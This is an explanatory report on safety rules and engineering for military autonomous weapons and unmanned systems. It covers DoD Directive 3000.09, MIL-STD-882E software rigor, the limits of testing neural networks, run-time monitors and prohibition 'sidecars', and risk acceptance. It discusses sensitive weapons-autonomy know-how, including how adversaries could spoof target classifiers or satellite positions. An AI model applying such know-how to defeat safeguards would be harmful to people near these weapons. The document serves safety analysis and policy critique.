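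Designers can prevent some wrong engagements by adding a check that does not use the classifier, such as a radar measurement of the target's length or a request for a friendly identification signal. The length measurement could distinguish an ambulance from a tank, and the identification request could protect a friendly tank whose transponder works. Neither would protect a civilian lorry about as long as a missile launcher. A contract should therefore set a maximum rate of wrong engagements as well as require that AI be kept away from the release circuits.

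### Tests and senior review

Directive 3000.09 requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested rigorously against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data. After later software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", but the directive sets no error rate. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

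Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

| Subject | Before development, officials verify that | Before fielding, officials verify that |
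|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stay within intended limits, or stop or ask | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
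| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The third row shows that officials must consider the risk to bystanders while the weapon is still a design. Oddly, the list for the second review has no matching item, although test results would be available by then. The testing requirement refers to the consequences of unintended engagements, so a careful reviewer would raise the subject anyway.

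Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (equipment) as targets
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again against materiel
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel

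The directive requires senior review of a weapon that selects people by itself, but does not ban it. A system like the Patriot of 2003, which killed three friendly airmen, would probably be exempt from that review as a supervised defence against missiles. The exemption is understandable because such weapons protect people from attacks that leave no time for discussion, but the Patriot deaths show that exempt weapons can still be unsafe.

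The exemptions depend on intended use as well as technical ability. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. The same drone could be exempt under one procedure and need three signatures under another. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for keeping weapons within their approved use, which is a weak safeguard if a software setting can change that use.

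The 2021 guide cites the 2012 directive, but the 2023 edition renumbered and reordered the directive's paragraphs. The exemptions moved from paragraph 4.c to 1.2.d and the senior review from 4.d to 1.2.c, so readers who match paragraphs by letter will confuse the two.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

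The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, there is no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued a new edition. Programs should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

The 2023 directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive one "has always been in the loop". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

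### Tighter or looser rules

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that June to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He argued that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). This is a good argument for testing against deception, since an enemy who learns which features a classifier uses to identify targets can add them to a friendly or civilian vehicle.

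Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 edition for keeping ambiguous terms and allowing waivers of senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since addressed part of this complaint with a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. Notification makes frequent waivers harder to hide but does not prevent them.

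The Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon with DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether the review process has ever stopped a dangerous weapon or only delayed useful ones.

The case for looser rules starts with military competition. Some US leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Jamming strengthens their case, because a drone that needs approval for each shot cannot fire once it loses its link. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy could be outdated within six months. Soldiers can also die while a working defence awaits approval. The directive accepts that safety does not mean "never engaging targets".

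But the 2023 rules may not have been much of an obstacle. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had made a vague process usable without adding major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who worked on that revision at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiment, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions to use force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but it does not define the borrowed phrase.

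The Pentagon could speed up review and still require stricter evidence. It could set a short deadline for the officials' decision and require each program to report the share of engagements it expects to be against the wrong target, at a realistic base rate. It could also state that approval of a target group lapses when the group scatters. The added requirements would not slow an urgent program much, since its engineers should already have this information.

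Both sides may be arguing about too small a part of the problem. The directive covers only weapons, so software that only recommends targets to planners can fall outside it. If old data put the Iranian school on a target list, a stricter review of the missile would not have helped. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. That would bring targeting software under review, though the Pentagon would need to set a limit so that the review did not cover every map and database a planner consults.

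## Software whose behaviour cannot be fully tested

A relay wears out, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from how often similar relays have failed. Software instead fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly or did not foresee, so one program's failure record is little help in predicting another's. The classifier in a weapon and the navigation software in a truck therefore need a different kind of safety evidence from the hardware around them.

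### How the standard grades software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how much control it has instead of how often it fails. Engineers decide which of five control categories a function belongs to and how severe the worst credible mishap would be. Together these give a software criticality index:

| Control category | What the software does | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
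|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another control entity must complete, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
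| 4 Influential | Informs the operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls nor reports anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing that the function needs:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
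| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety tests | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety tests | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety tests | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety tests | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

An index of 1 means that the function needs the closest scrutiny, but a well-built function with that index may be quite safe. If a program leaves some of the work undone, the program manager must either pay for that work or seek formal acceptance of the risk in the last column.

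### A driverless truck as an example

Suppose an army buys a driverless supply truck. Its navigation function could steer the truck into a soldier, so the severity is Catastrophic. The control category depends on the rest of the design:

| Design | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation software steers and brakes, and nothing else can stop the truck in time | 1 | 1 |
| A separate computer checks each path and can brake in time | 2 | 1 |
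| The navigation software requests each movement, another controller must carry it out, and redundant safeguards cover each hazard | 3 | 2 |
| The software suggests routes to a driver, who does not need them to avoid an accident | 4 | 3 |

Adding the separate computer makes the truck much safer, but the index stays at 1. When a mishap could kill someone, a single safeguard does not reduce the work required on the navigation software.

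The safeguard does count later, when engineers rate the risk from a defect they have found. An optional appendix suggests counting the independent safeguards that would still prevent the defect from causing a death. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A defect in the truck's navigation software would be Serious with the checking computer in place, and Medium if the truck also had a radar that could apply the brakes without either computer.

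At index 1, somebody has to analyse the code. For ordinary software this is laborious but possible. Suppose a program brakes a truck if the truck is moving and an object is closer than 20 m. Modified condition/decision coverage, a common test for critical code, shows that each condition can change the result by itself. Three cases are enough here: a near object with the truck moving, a far object with the truck moving, and a near object with the truck standing still.

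### Why learned functions do not fit

A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them, set during training. Testing the network on one photograph can run every line of that code and still reveal almost nothing about how it will handle the next photograph.

For this reason, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), a paper from the US Navy's weapons centres, says it is probably impossible to complete the top level of rigor for a learned function. Testing every input is impractical even for small networks. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

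They recommend giving the learned function less control, with category 3 as the goal. This lowers the index for a deadly hazard to 2, which no longer requires code analysis. The advice is good mainly because it forces designers to add safeguards. The problem of analysis remains, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. They list as an open question what such an analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

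In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense considered the existing method together with testing sufficient at the time, but expected it to fall short as autonomous software grew more complex.

A learned function may have no specification to verify it against. Engineers can specify that a truck must brake within half a second, but they train a network to recognise pedestrians by giving it examples. They can mathematically prove some properties of small networks, but they must first state each property exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

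Some software can also give different answers when it runs the same scenario twice. The guide tends to treat this as typical of AI, which is a little misleading because a neural network whose weights are fixed will normally give the same answer to exactly the same picture. However, a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and a small change in the light can sometimes change the network's answer.

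Finally, if the software keeps learning after its tests, the results describe a version that no longer exists.

The same guide states that putting AI into a system does not reduce the level of rigor required under MIL-STD-882E. A program may therefore be required to perform an analysis that nobody knows how to do. It can then field the function only if the responsible authority accepts the risk.

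### How many trials would be enough

If engineers cannot analyse a function, they can try it many times and count the failures. Suppose the true probability of failure in one trial is *p*. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

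The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The table applies the rule to a fleet of 100 test trucks that run day and night, with each trial lasting an hour:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time with 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |

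The last row is where MIL-STD-882E's Improbable level begins.

In practice, more testing is likely to be needed than the table suggests. A truck with a true failure rate of one in a million trials has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure. To have a 74% chance, its failure rate would have to be ten times lower than the rate being demonstrated. If it fails, engineers will want to correct the software, and testing of the corrected version starts again from zero.

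The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. A thousand laps of one dry test track provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because each lap repeats nearly the same conditions.

Testing can support a modest claim about a learned function, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 missions, but rarely a claim of fewer than one in a million. The same limit applies to testing ordinary software, but engineers can also read its code.

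### What simulation can and cannot add

A simulator can run three million trials in days if the army has enough computers. It can also produce situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a child running out from behind a burning vehicle, and repeat them with small changes. This makes simulation very good at finding failures. Engineers can rerun the same difficult cases after every software update.

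Simulation is much weaker as proof that failures are rare, because the 3/n rule then applies only to the simulated world. Suppose a simulator leaves out a real condition, such as mud on half the lens, that occurs in one mission in 10,000. If the truck fails in one in ten of those missions, its real failure rate from this cause alone is one in 100,000, which is ten times worse than one in a million. No number of simulated runs would reveal this.

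Showing by trial that conditions missing from a simulator affect fewer than one mission in 10,000 would take about 30,000 real missions with no such effect. Pentagon rules require the intended user or a suitable agency to verify, validate and accredit the models that support acquisition decisions. These checks can reveal that a simulator uses the wrong braking distance, but they are less likely to reveal a condition that nobody thought to include.

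The Department of Defense lists a mismatch between training data and real missions among its concerns about autonomy. If engineers build the simulator and the training set from the same recordings, both will probably lack the same conditions, and the software will do well in simulation because it is never tested in them.

### Switching learning off

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide deals with continued learning by treating it as a mode that people can turn on and off. Under the eleventh operational precept, the operator should be able to disable it. Under the thirteenth design precept, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. The cycle for a patrol drone might go like this:

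1. Engineers train the software, usually on computers on the ground.
2. They fix that version and test it.
3. The drone flies with learning switched off and uses only the tested version.
4. It may record data, and may even work out new decision rules, but it stores them without using them.
5. After the flight, engineers test the new rules at the level of rigor that the function requires.
6. If the rules pass, every drone of that type receives the same update.

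The last step matters because drones that learn separately would come to behave differently. Each would have to be tested as a separate system, and operators could no longer assume that what they knew about one drone applied to another.

The guide is inconsistent about unvalidated behaviour. One passage says the system must not be able to carry it out. Another allows learning during a mission if the value of the new behaviour outweighs the risk of using unvalidated decision rules. The thirteenth precept offers a way to reconcile them, since it covers only behaviour that could affect safety. On that reading, a drone could learn to compress its video better during flight, but could not learn a different way to land.

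Drawing that line can be difficult. One of the precept's examples is a drone that learns a new environmental profile from temperature and air density. Thin air reduces lift, so a wrong profile could lead the drone to fly too slowly and stall, even though learning the profile seems harmless. Anything that provides input to a safety function should count as part of it.

The guide also mentions validating new behaviour in real time. This is implausible for a single vehicle because validation would take thousands of independent trials, which cannot fit into one mission. The vehicle could check whether each new action stays within fixed limits, but that would give grounds to trust the limits without validating the behaviour itself.

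Turning off a drone's learning halfway through a mission does not remove any faulty behaviour it has already learned. The drone should also go back to the last tested version of its software, preferably in level flight, because the two versions may give different commands in the middle of a turn.

Fixed software is a disadvantage in war. If the enemy introduces a new decoy, drones that cannot adapt may mistake it for a real target until engineers have tested an update. This is a good reason to prepare a fast test process in advance, but not to let each drone experiment with its own weapons.

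### Keeping safety software separate

The ninth design precept in the 2021 guide calls for safety software to be physically and functionally separate from everything else. The guide describes a research aircraft whose flight-control computer crashed during a ground test the day before a flight. Code with no safety role had overwritten data that the flight controls needed, because both used the same area of memory.

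Functional separation divides the software into modules that can exchange only defined messages, which would have kept the unimportant code out of the flight controls' memory. Physical separation runs the modules on different processors, which also helps if a processor overheats or stops. The Department of Defense also recommends storing safety data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use, which could have exposed the damage on the research aircraft.

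Separation also makes the testing problem smaller. Suppose a truck's navigation software has a million lines of code and includes learned components, while the software that limits its speed has 2,000 lines and no learned components. If the two share a processor and memory, a reviewer has to consider how any part of the navigation software could disturb the speed limiter. If they are properly separate, the reviewer can examine the speed limiter's 2,000 lines thoroughly and rely on them regardless of what the navigation software does.

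### A monitor and a trusted recovery

The 2021 guide combines these ideas in what it calls a deterministic checkpoint. The checkpoint is modelled on F3269, ASTM International's standard practice for unmanned aircraft. The guide cites the 2017 edition, which ASTM revised in 2021. The standard's method, run-time assurance, has three main parts. A complex function, which may be a neural network, does the work but is not trusted. A simple monitor watches it, and one or more simple recovery functions can take over.

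For a drone with learned navigation, each cycle might go like this:

1. The learned function proposes a path.
2. The monitor calculates whether the drone could follow it and still recover without crossing a limit.
3. If so, the drone follows the path.
4. If not, the recovery function takes control and flies a tested manoeuvre, such as a turn back towards the middle of the area.
5. The learned function gets control back only when the drone is well inside its limits, so that the two do not keep swapping control at the edge.

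The monitor can also check timing. If the learned function should deliver a path ten times a second but has delivered nothing for half a second, the recovery function can take over before the drone reaches the end of its last path.

A monitor can block a neural network's dangerous paths without anyone having to understand the network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path on one mission in 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through on one mission in a million. Engineers can test each of the two rates with about 3,000 failure-free trials, instead of testing the combined rate with three million. For the monitor's trials, they can deliberately feed it dangerous paths.

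As with a weapon's safety barriers, a shared cause of failure can remove most of the monitor's benefit. For example, if the network and the monitor use the same camera, one fault can affect both. The monitor should have its own sensors, and its test paths should resemble the mistakes the network actually makes.

The guide's definition of a checkpoint is too broad because it includes review by a human operator, who is not deterministic. Operators who follow wrong recommendations, as students did in the flight-simulation experiment, give no predictable protection. A contract that requires a "deterministic checkpoint" should specify software and treat human approval as an additional safeguard.

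### A boundary the monitor can measure

The Department of Defense's limits on time, area and motion suit this design because the monitor can check them with a clock, a position sensor and a motion sensor.

Take a drone that flies at 50 m/s straight towards the edge of its permitted area. Its recovery manoeuvre is a level turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees. The radius of such a turn is:

r = v² / (g tan 30°)

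With *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, at 9.81 m/s², the radius is about 440 m. The drone moves that far towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. The monitor has to allow for other distances too:

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Turn | 440 m |
| Two seconds to detect the problem and begin the turn | 100 m |
| Error in the measured position | 50 m |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s during the 16 seconds that all this takes | 160 m |
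| Total | 750 m |

The monitor must therefore act when the drone is still 750 m inside the boundary. In a square area 10 km on each side, a fixed margin of that width would put 28% of the area off limits. A better monitor would account for the drone's heading, because a drone flying parallel to the boundary needs much less room. This makes the monitor slightly more complicated and so harder to verify, but the extra usable area seems worth it.

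Engineers can test this monitor thoroughly because its calculation uses only a handful of numbers, the correct answer is known for every combination, and whatever path the learned function proposes, that answer stays the same. But the monitor still depends on an accurate position. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals, the monitor may calculate correctly from the wrong position, so it needs a second source of position that the enemy cannot disturb in the same way.

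### An identity it cannot measure

The design works less well for a weapon's choice of target. The recovery action is simple, because the weapon just holds fire. But the monitor needs a measurable trigger, and no sensor measures whether a truck is hostile. To determine that, the monitor would need its own classifier, which would have the same problems as the one it was checking.

| | Geographic boundary | Target's identity |
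|---|---|---|
| What the monitor measures | Position, speed and heading | Only indirect signs, such as length or a friendly radio reply |
| Rule | Stay inside the line | Fire only on approved targets |
| Recovery | Turn back | Hold fire |
| Typical undetected error | Position is wrong | A harmless vehicle shows the same signs as the target |

A fictional program described by Nagy and colleagues has both problems. Two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. Each robot walks most of the way by satellite navigation. At a set distance, a separate switching function hands control to a neural network, which finds the recipient in colour and infrared images. The scenario closely resembles a missile with an image seeker. Delivery to the wrong person is classed as Catastrophic, and some bystanders look very similar to the recipient from the side.

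A monitor could check that the robot follows its waypoints and that the handover happens at the right distance, but not that the person in the picture is the right one. The designers could limit how many wrong people the robot might meet by letting it approach only inside a small area and for a few minutes, but safety within that area would still depend on the network.

The 2021 guide also suggests rejecting any prediction outside the learned model's confidence limits and referring the decision to a person. This helps when the confidence score is low. But the same network usually produces both the prediction and the score, and it can give a wrong prediction a high score when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

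A program therefore has to rely instead on realistic trials to measure error rates for identity. A contract could require fewer than one wrong engagement in 1,000 encounters, with about 3,000 error-free encounters as evidence. Such trials are expensive but possible, and they give the authority that accepts the risk a credible figure.

### Rules about what a system must never do

A proposal from June 2026 applies a similar design to underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact for most of a mission. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that military contracts describe what a system must do but give too little structure to what it must never do. They call these prohibitions negative requirements, such as not entering a restricted area or not continuing a mission after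 the sensors have degraded.

In one design, the mission software runs in a container, a package that keeps a program apart from others on the same computer. A second container, the "sidecar", holds a set of prohibitions and blocks any action that would break them. Each prohibition must trace back to a specific hazard, law or policy. After every retraining, engineers test the new mission software against the same prohibitions.

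The most useful addition to the 2021 guide is Fasano and Silva's suggestion to buy the sidecar under a separate contract item or from another company, so that those who profit from better mission performance do not also set the limits on it. A contractor under pressure to show longer patrols, for example, has a reason to narrow a safety margin.

The study applies the design only to an imaginary programme for a vehicle that surveys the seabed and listens for other vessels. No sidecar was built or tested, so the study supports the design as a reasonable way to organise the work but gives no evidence of how often a sidecar would catch a dangerous action.

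Fasano and Silva do not require separate hardware, which is a problem because containers on one computer usually share its operating system. If that system crashes, both the mission software and its guard could stop. The ninth design precept is safer because it also calls for physical separation.

The other problem is that satellite signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so its estimated position drifts. If the drift is 0.5% of the distance travelled, the error after 200 km is 1 km, and a sidecar with a fixed margin of 500 m could let the vehicle into a forbidden area without detecting it. The margin has to grow until the vehicle gets a new position fix.

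Some prohibitions are also hard to write as code. A ban on crossing a set line is easy to program, but the study would have the sidecar enforce legal and ethical limits too, and a rule against disproportionate harm depends on judgments that sensors cannot supply. Programmers would have to replace that rule with cruder ones, such as a ban on any action within a certain distance of a civilian cable, and lawyers would have to decide whether the replacements were close enough to the original.

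### The 62 gaps in the standard

The Pentagon knows that MIL-STD-882E needs revision. According to Hales, a technical group began looking for gaps in the standard on 31 May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. DeLuca and Vega reported that by October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps and had scheduled six meetings between August and October to review them. The group ranked the gaps by priority and proposed a broad correction for each.

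DeLuca and Vega gave the number of gaps but did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 62 concern learned software. Some probably do, since the working group's specialist advisers include the services' software safety authorities and the Pentagon's office for AI. The total does not measure how bad the standard is, because one gap about neural networks could matter more than thirty about outdated references.

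Hales described no changes to the software tables in the 2023 update. Any fix to them would have to wait for an F edition, and DeLuca and Vega expected the revision to come in increments, with a G edition after F.

The Department of Defense already allows programs to tailor the software tables if the service formally approves the changes, and advises that tailored versions should require at least as much work as the originals. A program buying a learned navigation function could keep the existing tasks and add its own, such as checking the training data for missing conditions, requiring a minimum number of failure-free trials since the last change, and testing the monitor separately with deliberately dangerous paths.

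## Who must follow the guidance and who accepts the risk

A program can plan extra tests for learned software, but its contractor has to run them only if the contract requires them. Nearly everything in the two guides for unmanned systems is also binding on the contractor only if the contract requires it.

### Guides, standards, contracts and directives

| Document | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
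| Guide | The 2007 and 2021 guides | Nobody, by itself |
| Standard | MIL-STD-882E | A contractor whose contract cites it |
| Contract requirement | "The vehicle shall stop within 20 m" | The company that signed |
| Directive or instruction | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's own officials and forces |

According to a note under the precepts in the Department of Defense's 2007 guide, the document "serves only as a guide," and "shall" and "should" reflect how concerned the safety community was. The guide uses "shall" for checking a vehicle's state before a task and "should" for loading its weapons late. The specialists probably chose "should" for loading because some users needed weapons ready at once, rather than because they were less worried about it, as the note literally implies.

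Every precept in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide uses "should". Some notes in its appendices use stricter wording, such as "must be justified" for deviations, but this does not make the guide binding.

Pentagon policy requires program managers to run a system safety program, so a manager who ignores the guides still has to look for hazards.

The notes to the 2021 guide recommend that programs turn its precepts into contract requirements, which makes them binding on the contractor. To apply the precept on aborting, for example, a contract could require that a gun stop firing within half a second of an abort command, and that the contractor demonstrate this in 3,000 trials without a failure. The contractor would then know exactly what to build, and the army would have grounds to refuse a gun that took two seconds.

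### One deviation from start to finish

Suppose a company designs a small one-way attack drone that ignores its radio during the last 15 seconds of its dive, so that an enemy cannot interfere with it. The operator cannot call off the attack in that time, even if a child runs into the street. This departs from the precept on aborting. Under the 2021 guide and MIL-STD-882E, the deviation might go through these steps:

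1. The program's safety team records the deviation and the engineering reason for it.
2. The team enters the hazard in the tracking log. It estimates that 6 flights in 10,000 would kill a bystander whom an abort could have saved. Each drone flies only once, so the hazard is Catastrophic and Remote, and the risk is Serious.
3. Reviewers examine the deviation at the first major program review. If they approve it, the adjusted set of precepts becomes the baseline for later reviews.
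4. A weapon safety board studies the evidence and asks whether the radio could stay on longer. The designers cut the silent period to 5 seconds, which lowers the estimate to 2 in 10,000.
5. The risk is still Serious, so a representative of the future users has to concur.
6. The designated authority accepts the remaining risk before the program exposes anybody to it.

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a program executive officer (who oversees several programs) accepts Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts High ones.

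The board's question would save about four lives over a purchase of 10,000 drones, but the risk level would still be "Serious". The person who signs should therefore see the expected number of deaths as well as the risk level.

The 2007 guide called for programs to address deviations at milestone decisions and formal design reviews. The 2021 guide added that the risk acceptance authority should review and approve any risk that results from not applying a precept. This is an improvement, because engineers at a design review may be willing to tolerate a risk that they have no authority to accept.

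A weakness of the procedure is that it depends on programs comparing their designs with the precepts. A program that skips this comparison will have no deviations on record, while a careful one may have a dozen, so an official who simply counted deviations would favour the less careful program.

### What the weapon safety boards do

The guides are voluntary, but many of the older weapon rules are not. The Department of Defense considers design standards for munitions, bomb racks, aviation systems and lasers to be mandatory. Safety organisations in each service review whether a program complies with them.

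Specialists on the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board examine a program's hazard analyses, test results and proposed safeguards. They can find the evidence inadequate or recommend changes, but acquisition officials generally remain the ones who formally accept the risk. This division is useful because the specialists are not responsible for the program's schedule.

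The Navy created its board after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. On 29 July 1967, a rocket on a parked fighter fired by accident and hit another aircraft. The fire and explosions that followed killed 134 people. Crews had been connecting rockets to their firing circuits before the aircraft reached the catapult, which saved time during launches but removed a safeguard against accidental firing while the deck was crowded.

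A weapon that several services will use could face more than one review board, each with its own questions. The 2021 guide describes a Joint Weapon Safety Review Board that examines such programs as part of the Pentagon's process for setting joint requirements. The Pentagon ordered an end to that process in August 2025, so managers of a joint program should confirm early which event now starts the review.

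A program should not use joint review to find the most lenient board. An Army specialist may know little about how the powerful radars on a ship's deck affect a weapon. If the Navy will use the weapon, someone who knows those radars needs to take part.

### NATO's airworthiness code and the British standard

STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness code for unmanned aircraft, covers fixed-wing military drones with a take-off weight between 150 and 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other traffic. In a country that has adopted it, the military aviation authority can refuse to certify a drone that does not comply. Designers have to show that the structure, engine, flight controls, data link and control station are safe enough for the drone to fly over people.

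The code's first edition, from 2009, does not cover the carriage and release of weapons, so an armed drone could meet every requirement even if nobody had examined its bomb rack. The 2009 edition also excludes flight that the crew cannot predict, and with it some of the software that most needs scrutiny. The code does not cover small quadcopters, ground robots or boats.

Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 is much broader. It can apply to any system that the Ministry of Defence buys, including weapons, and it binds the contractor once the contract cites it. The contractor must then manage safety systematically, keep records of hazards and supply evidence for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Detailed design rules for weapons, such as how many barriers must stand between a battery and a rocket motor, come from separate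 ordnance rules.

British safety law also requires those responsible to reduce even a tolerable risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the earlier example of a ground robot with two relays, a fleet of 1,000 would still be expected to kill about 0.05 mechanics over its life. If a £50 switch on each robot's service panel would remove all of that risk, the army would spend £1 million for each death avoided and should probably fit it. At £5,000 per robot, the figure would be £100 million, and the army could reasonably refuse.

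| | STANAG 4671 | Defence Standard 00-056 | 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Larger fixed-wing drones | Any defence system | Any unmanned system |
| How it becomes binding | A country adopts it for certification | The contract cites it | A contract turns precepts into requirements |
| Treatment of weapons | Release left out of the first edition | Included, without detailed design rules | Specific precepts on firing and targets |

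The guide is the least binding of the three, but it is the most useful on weapons. Developers of an armed drone of more than 150 kg could sensibly apply the NATO code to the aircraft and the guide's precepts to the weapon, with a safety case to show that the two are compatible.

### When a commercial drone gets a weapon

Suppose soldiers buy a quadcopter designed for photography and hang a grenade under it. When the quadcopter loses its radio link, it returns to where it took off. This helps a photographer, but if the grenade is still attached, the quadcopter carries it back to the soldiers who launched it.

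No part of the quadcopter has failed, and a million safe flights with a camera would not have revealed the hazard. The fourth programmatic precept of 2021, like the third in 2007, therefore calls for assessing the safety of off-the-shelf and reused items within the complete system. The Department of Defense also advises programs to test the whole system end to end.

For the armed quadcopter, engineers would at least need to check:

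- whether the added weight makes it unstable or shortens its flight so much that it cannot return
- what the release device does when the drone starts up, restarts or runs low on power
- whether the automatic return can be replaced by a flight to an empty area
- whether the manufacturer can change the software after the tests

Analysing the software is harder. If the drone's software can trigger the release, MIL-STD-882E may call for a code review, and a commercial manufacturer may refuse to provide the code. The army could instead treat the drone as untrusted and put the barriers in a release device under its own control, with a mechanical lock and a separate arming signal. A fault in the drone could still make it crash, but could not release the grenade. Engineers would examine a small device instead of an entire commercial autopilot.

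### Fast buying routes

The military has long fielded unmanned systems before the safety work was ready. According to the 2021 guide, many began as prototypes and went to war "without the benefit of an effective safety program" because troops found them so valuable. Two of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes, one for rapid prototyping and fielding and the other for software, still require a test strategy, but that does not guarantee independent scrutiny. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) cites a government audit which found that the Pentagon's independent testing office monitored only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast route. The office had gone from 126 civilian posts to 30 the year before.

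Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further for small drones in July 2025. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) covers drones in Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg):

| Check | Rule after July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Airworthiness, and the services' release of equipment to troops | Exempt, with few exceptions |
| Joint training standard | No longer applies; each service sets its own |
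| Weapon safety board | Must respond to arming requests within 30 days |
| Battery certification | Should take no more than a week |
| Software update | Possible within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's approval |

Colonels, Navy captains and officials of similar rank may also buy and test these drones, including laboratory prototypes and models that soldiers have built from approved parts.

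The weapon safety review therefore remains in place, but with a deadline. A board has only to "respond", so it could answer on day 30 that the evidence is inadequate. A manager who treated silence or a request for more data as approval would be misreading the memorandum.

The airworthiness exemption rests on the idea that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". This is a fair reason to require less paperwork for a single-use drone than for a fighter jet. Munitions have strict safety rules of their own, because they are stored beside the people who will use them. The comparison therefore supports lighter rules for the drone's wings and motors but, if anything, stricter rules for its warhead.

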